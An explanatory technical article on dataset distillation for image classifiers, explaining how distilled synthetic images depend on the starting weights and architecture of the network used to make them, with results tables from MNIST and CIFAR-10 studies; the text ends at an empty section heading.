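# Why distilled datasets depend on the network that made them

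## What dataset distillation is and how portability is measured

Dataset distillation is a machine-learning technique that replaces a large training set with a very small synthetic one. An image classifier normally learns from tens of thousands of labelled photographs, but with a distilled dataset it learns from perhaps a hundred images, or ten. An optimisation procedure sets every pixel of these images, rather than selecting them from the originals, with the sole aim of making a network trained on them do well on real photographs. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) named the task and first stated it formally in *Dataset Distillation*. Many later authors call it "dataset condensation".

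The compression is large. In *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 26.0% of the test images correctly after training on 100 randomly chosen real images, 65.3% after training on 100 distilled images, and 84.8% after training on all 50,000 real training images.

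The 65.3% was measured on a network with the same design as the one used to make the images. Networks of other designs often do considerably worse when trained on the same 100 images. This is a problem for neural architecture search, one of the main proposed uses of distilled data, in which an engineer trains hundreds of candidate designs on one small dataset and keeps the best.

### The two-level problem

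A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions get worse. Each step uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss.

Distillation wraps a second optimisation around this one. An inner loop trains a network on the synthetic set. An outer loop measures the trained network's loss on real data and changes the synthetic set to lower that loss. In notation close to that of Zhou, Nezhadarya and Ba (2022), in *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression*, the goal is

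$$\mathcal{S}^* = \arg\min_{\mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim P}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Alg}(\theta_0, \mathcal{S}),\, \mathcal{T}\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the real training set and $\mathcal{S}$ the synthetic one, each a list of images with labels. The starting weights $\theta_0$ are drawn from $P$, the usual distribution of random initial weights. $\mathrm{Alg}(\theta_0, \mathcal{S})$ is the set of weights a learning algorithm reaches at the end of the inner loop, after training on $\mathcal{S}$ from $\theta_0$. $\mathcal{L}(\cdot, \mathcal{T})$ is the resulting network's loss on the real data, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over draws of $\theta_0$, and $\mathcal{S}^*$ is the synthetic set that minimizes this average loss.

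The simplest inner loop is a single training step, and Wang and colleagues began there:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_0}\,\ell(\mathcal{S}, \theta_0),$$

where $\ell(\mathcal{S}, \theta_0)$ is the loss on the synthetic images, $\nabla_{\theta_0}$ its gradient with respect to the weights, and $\eta$ the step size, or learning rate. Their algorithm draws several sets of starting weights, takes this step from each, and computes the loss of the updated networks on a batch of real images. Since $\theta_1$ depends on the synthetic pixels through differentiable arithmetic, calculus gives the effect of each pixel on that real-data loss. The algorithm moves all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers it, adjusts $\eta$ in the same way, and repeats. (So a distilled dataset can contain learning rates as well as images.)

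The objective averages over $\theta_0$ so that the synthetic set works from many starting weights. When Wang and colleagues solved the problem for one fixed $\theta_0$, the images looked like noise and did not work well from other starting weights. But the objective does not average over network designs. Each $\theta_0$ is a list of numbers for one design, and $\mathrm{Alg}$ works only within that design. The objective therefore does not reward a synthetic set for working in a different network, and any success there is a by-product. Zhou and colleagues raise the idea of including several designs in the average, but warn that training may become unstable because different designs can call for very different changes to the same pixels.

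### Matching methods

An inner loop of many steps takes a lot of memory because the outer loop has to differentiate through all of them, which means storing the whole training run. Most methods that recur in this field therefore give up the exact objective and make the synthetic data reproduce some measurable effect of the real data. *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss* (2026) still groups these methods by what they match.

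Gradient matching compares single training steps. In *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) feed one network a batch of real images and a batch of synthetic images of the same class, compute the loss gradient for each batch, and change the synthetic pixels to make the two gradients point the same way. They measure the mismatch as one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients, summed over the output units of every layer. The network then trains briefly on the synthetic set, and the comparison repeats with the new weights.

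Trajectory matching compares longer stretches of training. Small errors in single steps can add up, and the survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) gives this short range as the motive for the change. Cazenavette and colleagues first train many networks on real data and save their weights along the way. They then start a new network from one of these saved points, $\theta^*_t$, train it for $N$ steps on synthetic images to reach $\hat\theta_{t+N}$, and compare the result with the saved weights $M$ real-data steps further on:

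$$\frac{\lVert \hat\theta_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+M} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+M} \rVert^2}.$$

The outer loop lowers this ratio so that $N$ steps on synthetic images have about the same effect as $M$ steps on real ones, where $M$ is much larger than $N$.

Distribution matching drops the inner loop. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, pass real and synthetic images of one class through a network with random, untrained weights and compare their average features, the numbers the network computes just before its final classification layer. They repeat this with many random networks and adjust the synthetic pixels to bring the averages closer together. On CIFAR-10 at 500 synthetic images, the method needed less than 20 minutes to reach the accuracy that a gradient-matching method reached in 15 hours. Comparing averages is crude, since two sets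 of features can have the same average and differ in every other respect. Most later versions still compare only averages, as *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) points out.

The methods are related. Zhao and Bilen show that, for a batch from one class, the gradient at the last layer is a weighted average of features, with more weight on images that the network gets wrong. All of the methods also compute their targets inside a particular network, so the choice of network affects the pixels with every method.

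### Networks, labels and data

The network used during distillation, called the distillation network, is usually a small one named ConvNet. For CIFAR-10 it has three identical blocks. Each block slides 128 small filters over the image (a convolution), rescales the results, sets negative values to zero, and halves the resolution by averaging neighbouring values. A single linear layer then produces a score for each class. Researchers add a fourth or fifth block for larger images.

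Researchers then test the distilled images on bigger or older designs. AlexNet, from 2012, is an early deep convolutional network. VGG is a deeper stack of convolutions with a single path from input to output. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. A vision transformer, the design least like ConvNet, cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to relate every patch to every other.

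Many of these networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through the network to a standard mean and spread. Instance normalization computes the mean and spread from one image at a time, while batch normalization uses all the images in the current batch. Batch statistics are unreliable when there are only ten training images in total, so Zhao and colleagues replaced batch normalization with instance normalization when they trained VGG and ResNet on distilled images. Zhao and Bilen, however, used batch normalization in every network of their cross-architecture comparison. Results labeled "ResNet" in different papers can therefore come from different networks.

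Experiments mostly use standard datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour training photographs of objects and animals, 32 pixels square. Both have ten classes and 10,000 test images. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and many distillation experiments shrink the pictures or use a ten-class subset. Researchers give the size of a distilled dataset in images per class (IPC), so 10 IPC means 100 images on CIFAR-10 but 10,000 on the full 1,000-class ImageNet.

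Labels can carry information too. An ordinary label names one class, while a soft label gives a probability for every class and is usually the output of a trained network. Zhou and colleagues let the outer loop adjust the labels together with the pixels. Their labels are raw scores, not strictly probabilities, but serve the same purpose. In CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, the learned label for "girl" had almost equally high values for girl, woman, man, boy and baby. Adjustable labels raised accuracy from 1.6% to 7.5% on ImageNet at 1 IPC but made no difference on CIFAR-10 at 10 IPC. When only one of two methods uses such labels, comparing their results tests the labels as well as the images.

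### The standard test

To test portability, researchers usually distil a dataset with one network, then train networks of several designs on it from new random weights and measure their accuracy on real test images. Zhao and colleagues made five synthetic sets per experiment and trained 20 networks on each, so their figures are averages over 100 networks, while later papers often use only five.

The cross-architecture gap is the accuracy of the distillation network's own architecture minus that of another architecture, after both are trained on the same distilled data. In the first large table of these gaps, Zhao and colleagues used ConvNet to distill MNIST to one image per class. Fresh ConvNets trained on those images reached 91.7% accuracy and VGG reached 83.4%, a gap of 8.3 points. The gap can also be negative. When the images were made with a plain network without convolutions, fresh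 networks of that design reached 70.5% and ResNet reached 80.9%, a gap of −10.4 points.

Zhong and Liu (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Architecture Overfitting on Distilled Datasets*, call the loss of accuracy in other networks architecture overfitting. The term fits only the loss that arises because the data were made to suit one architecture, but the raw accuracy gap can have other causes. Large networks trained from scratch on only 100 images, real or synthetic, tend to do worse than small ones because so few examples leave most of their behaviour undetermined. Zhao and Bilen explain the lower scores of the more complex networks in their experiments in much the same way.

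The 8.3 points for VGG look like a case of this. When Zhao and colleagues distilled MNIST with VGG itself, VGG reached only 81.7% on the resulting images, slightly less than on ConvNet's. ConvNet reached 90.1% on VGG's images, so the images were not poor. VGG was worse than ConvNet at learning from ten digits, whichever network had distilled them.

Zhao and colleagues also ran Wang and colleagues' code to distil MNIST into 100 images with LeNet, an early convolutional network. New LeNets trained on these images reached 79.5% accuracy, but VGG reached only 11.4%, about the same as guessing. VGG can learn from 100 synthetic digits, since it reached 92.9% on the 100 that gradient matching produced with the same LeNet. Zhao and colleagues partly attributed VGG's poor result to the learned step sizes, which suited LeNet's training and hindered other networks, so the images may not be the only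 cause.

Sometimes both effects are present and can be roughly separated. When trained on ten MNIST images distilled with an instance-normalized ConvNet, a new ConvNet of the same kind reached 91.7% accuracy, and one with batch normalization reached 56.7%, a difference of 35 points from changing one type of layer. But batch normalization also trailed instance normalization by 10 to 12 points on sets that Zhao and colleagues had distilled with other normalization layers, or with none. So about 23 to 25 points come from the match between the images and the layer, and the rest from batch normalization's trouble with tiny datasets. This split is approximate because the sets have only ten images, the task is easy, and the 56.7% varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 6.5 points).

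A more general control is to train the same architectures on an equal number of real images and measure how much their results differ. Zhong and Liu report that architectures differ more on distilled data than on a real subset, which is evidence that distillation itself contributes to the gap.

### Architecture, starting weights and starting images

The word "initialization" is confusing in this literature because most authors, including Zhao and colleagues, use it both for a network's weights before training and for the synthetic images before the outer loop has changed them. Both are distinct from the network's architecture, which is which layers it has, how large they are, and how they connect.

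Starting weights are the numbers that fill this layout before training. Two ConvNets with the same architecture normally have entirely different starting weights, because each gets its own random draw. Software libraries also differ in the rule for drawing them. The methods of Zhao and Bilen and of Cazenavette and colleagues use Kaiming initialization, while Zhou and colleagues use LeCun initialization, which gives the random numbers a different spread.

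The synthetic images start as either random noise or a few real photographs, and the choice seems to matter little. On CIFAR-100 with one image per class, Cazenavette and colleagues got 24.3% accuracy starting from real images and 22.9% starting from noise. Zhou and colleagues found that images that started very differently looked quite similar after optimisation.

Every evaluation network begins from new starting weights, even when it has the same architecture as the distillation network. The 65.3% on CIFAR-10 is a same-architecture score measured this way. A distilled dataset that worked only from the weights used to make it would fail even on that same architecture, so the problem would show up without testing a VGG or a ResNet.

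## Images distilled for one set of starting weights

Wang and colleagues made datasets of this kind in 2018, before trying to make more portable ones. The simplest version of their method always takes the single training step described earlier from the same starting weights $\theta_0$. It searches for the synthetic images and step size that minimize $\ell(\mathcal{T}, \theta_1)$, the loss on real data after that step. Because this version doesn't average over different starting weights, the optimization can exploit any accidental feature of this particular $\theta_0$.

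Distilled images work well when the network has the starting weights they were made for. On MNIST, ten images (one per digit) raised the test accuracy of a LeNet with fixed starting weights from 12.9%, close to guessing, to 93.8%. Training took three steps, each a full pass over the ten images. LeNet reaches about 99% after ordinary training on all 60,000 images. On CIFAR-10, 100 images raised the accuracy of a network with fixed starting weights from 8.8% to 54.0%, compared with about 80% after full training.

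Wang and colleagues also distilled images with the average over random starts, and tested these on 200 new networks. Here are both kinds of distilled set beside several baselines made from real images, with test accuracy in percent:

| Training data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 distilled images, one known start | 96.6 | 54.0 |
| 100 distilled images, random starts | 79.5 ± 8.1 | 36.8 ± 1.2 |
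| The average real image of each class, reused at every step | 77.1 ± 2.7 | 22.3 ± 0.7 |
| 100 cluster centres of real images (k-means) | 76.4 ± 9.5 | 22.5 ± 3.1 |
| 100 real images, best fifth of many random sets | 73.0 ± 7.6 | 23.4 ± 1.3 |
| 100 random real images | 68.6 ± 9.8 | 21.3 ± 1.5 |

On MNIST, the random-start images barely beat ten blurry class averages. They also do worse than labelling each test digit by its nearest cluster centre, which uses no network and reaches 92.2% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they clearly beat real images.

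The real-image baselines also understate how well real images can train a network, because Wang and colleagues gave every network at most a few dozen training steps. Zhao and colleagues later got 95.1% from 100 random real MNIST digits, using a ConvNet and no such limit. So the MNIST figures mostly show that distilled images train a network quickly, and they don't show that 100 distilled digits hold more information than 100 real ones.

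### What the fixed and random figures measure

The 96.6% and 79.5% accuracies come from two different sets of images, each tested under the conditions it was made for. The difference of 17 points (also 17 on CIFAR-10) is the accuracy lost by making 100 images work for many sets of starting weights instead of one. It doesn't show how much accuracy drops when fixed-start images are used in the wrong network. Measuring that would take another experiment, in which networks with new random weights train on the fixed-start images.

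Wang and colleagues write that images distilled for one set of starting weights "do not generalize well to other initializations", but they give no number. Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2019) extended the method to learned soft labels and to text in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*. They repeat the warning, also without a number.

A year later, the same two authors proposed using this weakness for security (*SecDD*, Sucholutsky and Schonlau, 2020). Their scheme is for someone who must train a remote network on confidential data over a channel that others can read. The sender distils the data for that network's starting weights, which then work like a password. An eavesdropper who has the images but not the weights should be unable to train a useful network.

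The scheme's security depends on how badly a network with the wrong starting weights does. If such a network reached even 60% on MNIST, the images would be giving away a good deal to someone without the password. Sucholutsky and Schonlau call their experiments exploratory and report only the intended network's accuracy, which is over 95%. Networks with other starting weights very probably do fail, since simple algebra makes this hard to avoid, but none of these works shows how badly.

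### The linear case

Wang and colleagues work out the algebra for linear regression. Each input is a row of $D$ numbers. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and the loss is half the average squared error. Stack $M$ synthetic inputs into an $M \times D$ matrix $\tilde d$ and their targets into a column $\tilde t$. The gradient of the loss on these points is $\tfrac{1}{M}\tilde d^{\top}(\tilde d\,\theta_0 - \tilde t)$, so one step of size $\eta$ leads to

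$$\theta_1 = \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{M}\,\tilde d^{\top}\tilde d\Big)\theta_0 + \frac{\eta}{M}\,\tilde d^{\top}\tilde t .$$

Only the bracketed term depends on $\theta_0$. Suppose the real data have a single best set of weights. For $\theta_1$ to equal those weights for every $\theta_0$, the bracket must be zero, so $\tfrac{\eta}{M}\tilde d^{\top}\tilde d$ must be the identity matrix. The identity matrix has rank $D$, but $\tilde d^{\top}\tilde d$ has rank at most $M$, so the synthetic set needs at least as many points as the inputs have dimensions ($M \geq D$).

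Suppose a linear model has two weights, and the best weights for the real data are $(3, -1)$. The synthetic dataset is one point with input $(3, -1)$ and target 10, and the step size is 0.1. A model that starts at $(0, 0)$ predicts 0 for this point, which is 10 too low, so one gradient step adds $0.1 \times 10 \times (3, -1)$ and moves the weights to $(3, -1)$.

If the weights start at $(1, 1)$, the model predicts 2, which is 8 too low. The step adds $0.8 \times (3, -1)$, so the weights end at $(3.4, 0.2)$. They miss the target by $(0.4, 1.2)$, which equals the bracket multiplied by $(1, 1)$.

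Two points solve the problem. If their inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, their targets are 3 and −1, and the step size is 2, then $\tfrac{\eta}{M}\tilde d^{\top}\tilde d$ is the identity. The bracket is then zero, and one step leads to $(3, -1)$ from any starting weights.

More steps on the single point would not have helped. At $(3.4, 0.2)$ the model already predicts 10, so the error is zero and training stops. In general, every update is a weighted sum of the synthetic inputs, and so the weights can only move within the span of those inputs. Any part of $\theta_0$ at right angles to all of them is still there after a million steps. (New points at each step do widen the span, but they count towards the total, and the total still has to reach $D$.)

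In the linear case, one point is enough when the starting weights are known, whatever the number of dimensions, whereas an unknown start requires $D$ points. The single point's input only has to lie along the line from $\theta_0$ to the best weights, with a target and step size that make one step cover the distance. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, far more than the ten or 100 images in these synthetic sets. Wang and colleagues take the result to suggest that no small distilled set can work from arbitrary starting weights.

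That bound is for the worst case, where training must reach the exact optimum from every possible start. Real starting weights are small random numbers near zero. Starting from $(0.1, 0.1)$, training on the single point in the example misses the optimum by only $(0.04, 0.12)$. If the real inputs hardly vary in the direction of the error, even a larger error reduces accuracy only slightly. A small set can therefore do well on average over a narrow range of starts.

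Distilling images that work for different starting weights is harder with deep networks, because the gradient an image produces depends on all the weights at once. The same image can produce quite different gradients for two sets of starting weights of the same size, so Wang and colleagues look for distributions of starting weights whose members behave alike.

### When the starts resemble one another

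"Dataset Distillation" tested networks already trained on one set of digits, using 100 distilled images to adapt them to another. The sets were MNIST, the postal digits of USPS, and SVHN, which has house numbers photographed from the street. From USPS to MNIST, images made for one known network gave 93.2% accuracy, and images made for many such networks gave 92.7% on networks they had not been made for. The figures were 97.9% and 95.4% from MNIST to USPS, and 96.2% and 85.2% from SVHN to MNIST.

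Distilling images for many sets of starting weights instead of one thus lowered accuracy by 0.5, 2.5 and 11 points, compared with 17 for untrained networks. The loss was smaller partly because these networks could already recognize many digits. Without any adaptation, the USPS networks scored 67.5% on MNIST and the MNIST networks scored 90.4% on USPS. In the SVHN case, 100 random real digits gave 84.6% accuracy, nearly as high as the images distilled for many networks.

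Sometimes a fixed start is no handicap, because everyone has the same weights. Wang and colleagues took a single AlexNet trained on ImageNet and distilled one image per class to adapt it to PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. This gave 70.8%, against 75.6% after training on the full dataset and 19.4% with one random real photograph per class. On a collection of 200 bird species the three figures were 38.8%, 41.2% and 7.1%. Anyone who downloads that AlexNet can use those images. (The theorem behind subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to it, likewise assumes that both start from the same weights.)

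The participants can also agree on starting weights in advance. In *Distilled One-Shot Federated Learning* (2020), a server draws one $\theta_0$ and shares it with many clients that hold private data. Each client distils its own data for that $\theta_0$ and sends back the result, so the raw data never leave the client. The server then joins the clients' distilled data into one sequence and trains on them in turn. It therefore reaches most of the distilled data only after other clients' data have moved the weights away from $\theta_0$, so it still matters that the distilled data tolerate some change in the weights.

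### Why fixed-start images look like noise

The ten MNIST images that trained LeNet to 93.8% accuracy look like random static. Images optimised over many sets of starting weights look more like their classes, and Wang and colleagues point to a recognisable ship among the CIFAR-10 set. Wang and colleagues and Sucholutsky and Schonlau both explain the static by saying that images distilled for fixed starting weights contain information about those weights, $\theta_0$, as well as about the dataset, and that the information about $\theta_0$ looks like noise.

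The linear case shows how this can happen. For a known start, the ideal synthetic input is proportional to the best weights minus the starting weights $\theta_0$. In a linear classifier that works directly on pixels, the best weights for a class form something like a blurred template of it, while the starting weights are random numbers. The ideal image is therefore the template plus noise that cancels $\theta_0$. When the optimisation averages over many starts, noise that would help one network hurts another, so only the template remains. In a deep network, the relationship between pixels and weights is much more complicated, so the noise need not resemble $\theta_0$, but the optimisation still favours images that compensate for those particular starting weights.

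Wang and colleagues used different random-start images for each of ten training steps, and those for the early steps looked noisier than those for the later ones. This fits the account above, because the early images act on weights that are still close to their random values, while by the later steps the networks have probably become more alike.

Sucholutsky and Schonlau asked whether distilled data store information about the dataset or only about the network's starting weights. They distilled 100 images with learned soft labels over random starting weights, then trained 200 new networks on them. These networks reached 82.7% accuracy on MNIST and 39.8% on CIFAR-10, so much of the stored information must be about the dataset. With known starting weights, accuracy was 98.6% and 60.0%. On CIFAR-10, soft labels had added 6 points with known starting weights but only 3 with random ones, so some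 of the extra information the labels can hold is apparently also specific to the starting weights.

In their experiments with text, the accuracy lost when the starting weights were random rather than known varied widely. Each distilled "sentence" is a grid of numbers in the format that a language network uses for words. In classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was 75.0% with known starting weights and 73.4% with random ones. In sorting the TREC50 questions into 50 types, 500 distilled sentences gave 57.6% with known weights but only 11.0% with random ones, hardly more than the 8.2% from random real sentences. With 1,000 distilled sentences, the figures were 67.4% and 42.1%. A larger set seems to help most when the starting weights are unknown, as the linear case suggests, though the two runs also used different numbers of training steps.

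The look of the images doesn't reliably show whether a distilled dataset is tied to one set of starting weights. Natural photographs could in principle be as closely tied to one start as random noise. In one version of SecDD, Sucholutsky and Schonlau leave the images as random noise and learn only the soft labels. In another, they use pictures from an unrelated dataset. The images then contain nothing about the task or about $\theta_0$, and only the labels are fitted to them.

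### Training against many starts

Wang and colleagues' remedy, averaging over random starting weights, depends on how well they sample those weights. They draw between 4 and 16 sets at each optimisation step. The 200 test networks averaged 79.5% on MNIST with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so many fell well short of the average. Wang and colleagues list sensitivity to the distribution of starting weights as an open problem.

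Zhao and colleagues built regular resets into gradient matching. They first consider matching the final weights of one network, but reject this because it would produce images for only one set of starting weights. Their algorithm instead draws a random network, matches gradients while that network trains on the synthetic images, and then starts again with a new one, using 1,000 networks in all. The matching therefore covers many stages of training and many sets of starting weights.

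They tested the method on the same two network designs that Wang and colleagues had used. With 100 images and random starts, it reached 93.9% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 96.6% for a known start in 2018. The standard deviation fell from 8.1 points to 0.6. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose much less, from 36.8% to 39.1%. Resets cannot explain all of the improvement, because the objective also changed and Wang and colleagues had also averaged over starts.

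Trajectory matching gets its variety from the recorded training runs that the synthetic images have to reproduce. For the CIFAR datasets, Cazenavette and colleagues trained 200 networks on real data, each from its own random start. Training all 200 took about eight GPU-hours, and each run takes up about 60 megabytes of storage. Each distillation step uses a random point from the earlier part of a randomly chosen run. Sampling only from the very beginning would miss much of what happens in training, while including the late part would waste steps on stretches where the weights barely move.

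Cazenavette and colleagues also varied the number of runs, for CIFAR-100 at one image per class. Accuracy on new networks rose steeply between one run and 20, and had almost levelled off by 200. They find this remarkable, given how many weights a network has. If each set of starting weights needed its own kind of image, 200 runs would be far too few. ConvNets with different random weights must therefore respond to training images in largely similar ways, at least in the respects that matter here.

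The 17-point accuracy gap between known and random starts in 2018 was therefore not inevitable. Trajectory matching reaches 65.3% on CIFAR-10 with 100 images from random starts, well above the 54.0% that Wang and colleagues got from a known start. ConvNet is a slightly better network than theirs (84.8% against about 80% after full training), but that accounts for only part of the difference. A fixed-start version of trajectory matching might do better still, so these figures don't show how much of the gap remains.

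When a method trains one network, resets it and trains the next, consecutive updates of the pixels all come from nearly the same network. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues' method, FRePo, keeps a pool of ten networks that have different random starts and have trained for different numbers of steps. For each update of the synthetic images, FRePo draws one network at random from the pool and solves for its last layer exactly instead of unrolling a training run. That network then takes one training step on the new images and returns to the pool. After 100 steps, a new random network replaces it.

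Zhou and colleagues tested the design on CIFAR-100 at one image per class. A pool of one is the same as training and resetting a single network, and every larger pool they tried did better. Ten was a reasonable size, though not the best. Accuracy also suffered if they replaced networks too soon or too late.

They also tried replacing the exact last-layer solution with ordinary differentiation through a single training step, but accuracy on real test images then kept falling as distillation went on. They think the images had become fitted to a training run of that length. Distilled data can evidently depend on the training schedule as well as the starting weights, and varying those weights does not prevent this by itself.

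### How much the seed still matters

With these precautions, the starting weights of the evaluation network make little difference as long as its architecture stays the same. For 100 images distilled from CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy over five new networks was 0.7 points for trajectory matching and 0.4 for FRePo.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report on random seeds, but those seeds control how the images are generated, not the network's starting weights. *Taming Diffusion for Dataset Distillation with High Representativeness* (2025) repeats its image sampling with ten seeds on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, at 10 images per class. Its lead of roughly 27.5% over an earlier method held across the seeds. The seed matters more in the smallest sets. *Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration-Exploitation Optimization* (2026) tried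 three seeds for the initial images and found that accuracy varied by up to 2% at one image per class, enough to make it difficult to compare methods fairly at that size.

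## One distilled CIFAR-10 set trained on several architectures

Changing the architecture lowers accuracy far more than changing the starting weights, although the drop looked small in the first test of this. Zhao and colleagues distilled MNIST to one image per digit with each of six networks, then trained all six on every distilled set. In the table below, each row is a distillation network, each column is an evaluation network, and the entries are test accuracy in percent. MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the plain network without convolutions.

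| Images made with | MLP | ConvNet | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 70.5 | 63.9 | 77.3 | 70.9 | 53.2 | 80.9 |
| ConvNet | 69.6 | 91.7 | 85.3 | 85.1 | 83.4 | 90.0 |
| LeNet | 71.0 | 90.3 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 89.0 |
| AlexNet | 72.1 | 87.5 | 84.0 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 88.9 |
| VGG | 70.3 | 90.1 | 83.9 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 89.1 |
| ResNet | 73.6 | 91.6 | 86.4 | 85.4 | 83.4 | 89.4 |

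It hardly mattered which of the five convolutional networks made the images. ResNet scored between 88.9% and 90.0% on all of their five sets, and the scores of the other four each varied by 2.5 to 4.2 points across the sets. It mattered more which network was trained on the images, since the best and worst scores on each set differed by about 8 to 10 points.

If images suited the network that made them, each network would have a home advantage. Write $a_{ij}$ for the accuracy of network $j$ on images made with network $i$. The average home advantage of networks 1 and 2 is then

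$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{11} + a_{22}) - (a_{12} + a_{21})\big].$$

The subtraction cancels the effect of one network being generally better at learning or at making images. For ConvNet and VGG, $h$ is −0.05 points, and for ConvNet and ResNet it is −0.25, so neither pair has any home advantage. For ConvNet and MLP it is 14 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a convolution responds to a pen stroke the same way wherever it lies, while an MLP has separate weights for every pixel position.

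Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation*, repeated the experiment with a modified method that also compares the size of the gradients and their average over all classes. Convolutional networks could again mostly learn from each other's images, but ConvNet's images were now best for all six networks, whereas ResNet's had been best or joint best for four of the six in the 2020 table. ConvNet's accuracy on ResNet's images fell from 91.6% to 82.3%. Jiang and colleagues attribute these changes to tuning the method's settings on ConvNet. One network's images may therefore seem more portable than another's only because the method was tuned on that network.

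MNIST is also an easy test. Training ConvNet on ten real digits, each chosen because it is close to the centre of its class, already gives 89.2% accuracy, so distillation adds only 2.5 points. The distilled digits look like typical digits, which any of these networks can use. On CIFAR-10 at 10 IPC, real images chosen in the same way give 31.6%, while trajectory matching gives 65.3%. Distillation adds 33.7 points there, so much more of the accuracy could come from features that suit one network and not another.

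Zhao and colleagues distilled CIFAR-10 into 100 images with a standard ConvNet, then used them to train 720 ConvNet variants that differed in features such as width, depth and normalization layers. For the ten leading designs, accuracy on the distilled images had a rank correlation of 0.79 with accuracy after full training (1 would mean the same order). With 100 random real images, the correlation was −0.21. The search took 19 minutes, compared with six days using full training. But all 720 designs came from the same family, and results are much worse between families.

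### Larger gaps on CIFAR-10

Zhong and Liu took CIFAR-10 sets distilled by three methods with a three-layer ConvNet, and trained four other networks on them. The table gives the accuracies before they applied any of their remedies. The number in a network's name is its number of layers. DATM is a 2024 form of trajectory matching that chooses which part of training to match based on the size of the distilled set.

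| Method | IPC | ConvNet | AlexNet | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRePo | 1 | 44.3 | 41.8 | 44.0 | 34.4 | 25.9 |
| FRePo | 10 | 63.0 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| FRePo | 50 | 70.5 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 60.5 |
| Trajectory matching | 1 | 48.3 | 40.5 | 39.3 | 37.2 | 22.4 |
| Trajectory matching | 10 | 63.6 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 48.9 | 28.1 |
| Trajectory matching | 50 | 70.2 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 62.3 | 53.1 |
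| DATM | 10 | 58.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| DATM | 50 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 54.4 |
| DATM | 500 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 79.8 |

Trained on the 100 trajectory-matching images, ConvNet reaches 63.6% accuracy, ResNet-18 48.9% and ResNet-50 28.1%. With plenty of real data, the order reverses and both ResNets clearly beat ConvNet. An engineer who used these 100 images to choose between the three would therefore pick the one that performs worst when real data is plentiful.

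Methods also differ widely in how well their images work on other networks. FRePo and trajectory matching score within a point of each other on ConvNet at 10 IPC, but ResNet-50 does 16 points better on FRePo's images. VGG-11 scores 11 points below ConvNet on the trajectory-matching images and less than 2 points below it on FRePo's. A high score on ConvNet is therefore a poor predictor of how well other networks will do.

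Cazenavette and colleagues saw similar figures for trajectory matching and concluded that their images "do not seem to suffer from much over-fitting" to ConvNet. They were comparing their method, on the same evaluation network, with others such as DSA, a form of gradient matching that applies the same random crops, flips and colour changes to the real and synthetic images. Trajectory matching beat DSA by 12.2 points on ConvNet, 7.1 on VGG and 3.6 on ResNet, but was 1.7 points behind on AlexNet. Its images were therefore the better choice for a VGG or a ResNet, but most of the improvement on ConvNet did not carry over to ResNet, and none of it did to AlexNet.

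### From ten images to 5,000

On trajectory-matching images, ResNet-50 trails ConvNet by 25.9 points at 1 IPC, 35.5 at 10 and 17.1 at 50. The gap grows between 1 and 10 IPC partly because no network does much worse than the 10% it would get by guessing, which keeps the gap small when ConvNet itself scores low. If we subtract those 10 points from both scores, ResNet-50 gets 32% of ConvNet's accuracy at 1 IPC, 34% at 10 and 72% at 50, so nearly all the improvement in transfer comes between 10 and 50 IPC.

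FRePo's gap for ResNet-50 stays at about 18.5 points from 1 to 10 IPC and falls to 10.0 at 50 IPC. DATM's gap falls from 29.4 points at 10 IPC to 15.6 at 50 IPC. At 500 IPC, ResNet-50 (79.8%) and ResNet-18 (82.5%) both outperform ConvNet (76.5%) on DATM's set.

ConvNet's 76.5% is low partly because the baseline training recipe did not suit it. Zhong and Liu used a better optimiser and stronger augmentation on the same 5,000 images and got 83.3% with ConvNet and 86.0% with ResNet-18. This reduced ResNet-18's lead from 6.0 points to 2.7.

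The reversal occurs with FRePo as well as DATM. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 overtakes ConvNet on FRePo's images at 50 IPC (46.7% against 42.1%), which is also 5,000 images. On DATM's images, ResNet-18 is still behind at 50 IPC but ahead at 100 IPC.

A similar reversal occurs with real data. When Zhong and Liu trained the networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, the two ResNets did worse than ConvNet on subsets of fewer than about 1,000 images and better on larger ones. The gaps at 10 IPC may therefore show only that 100 images are too few for ResNet-50.

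### The same networks on 100 real images

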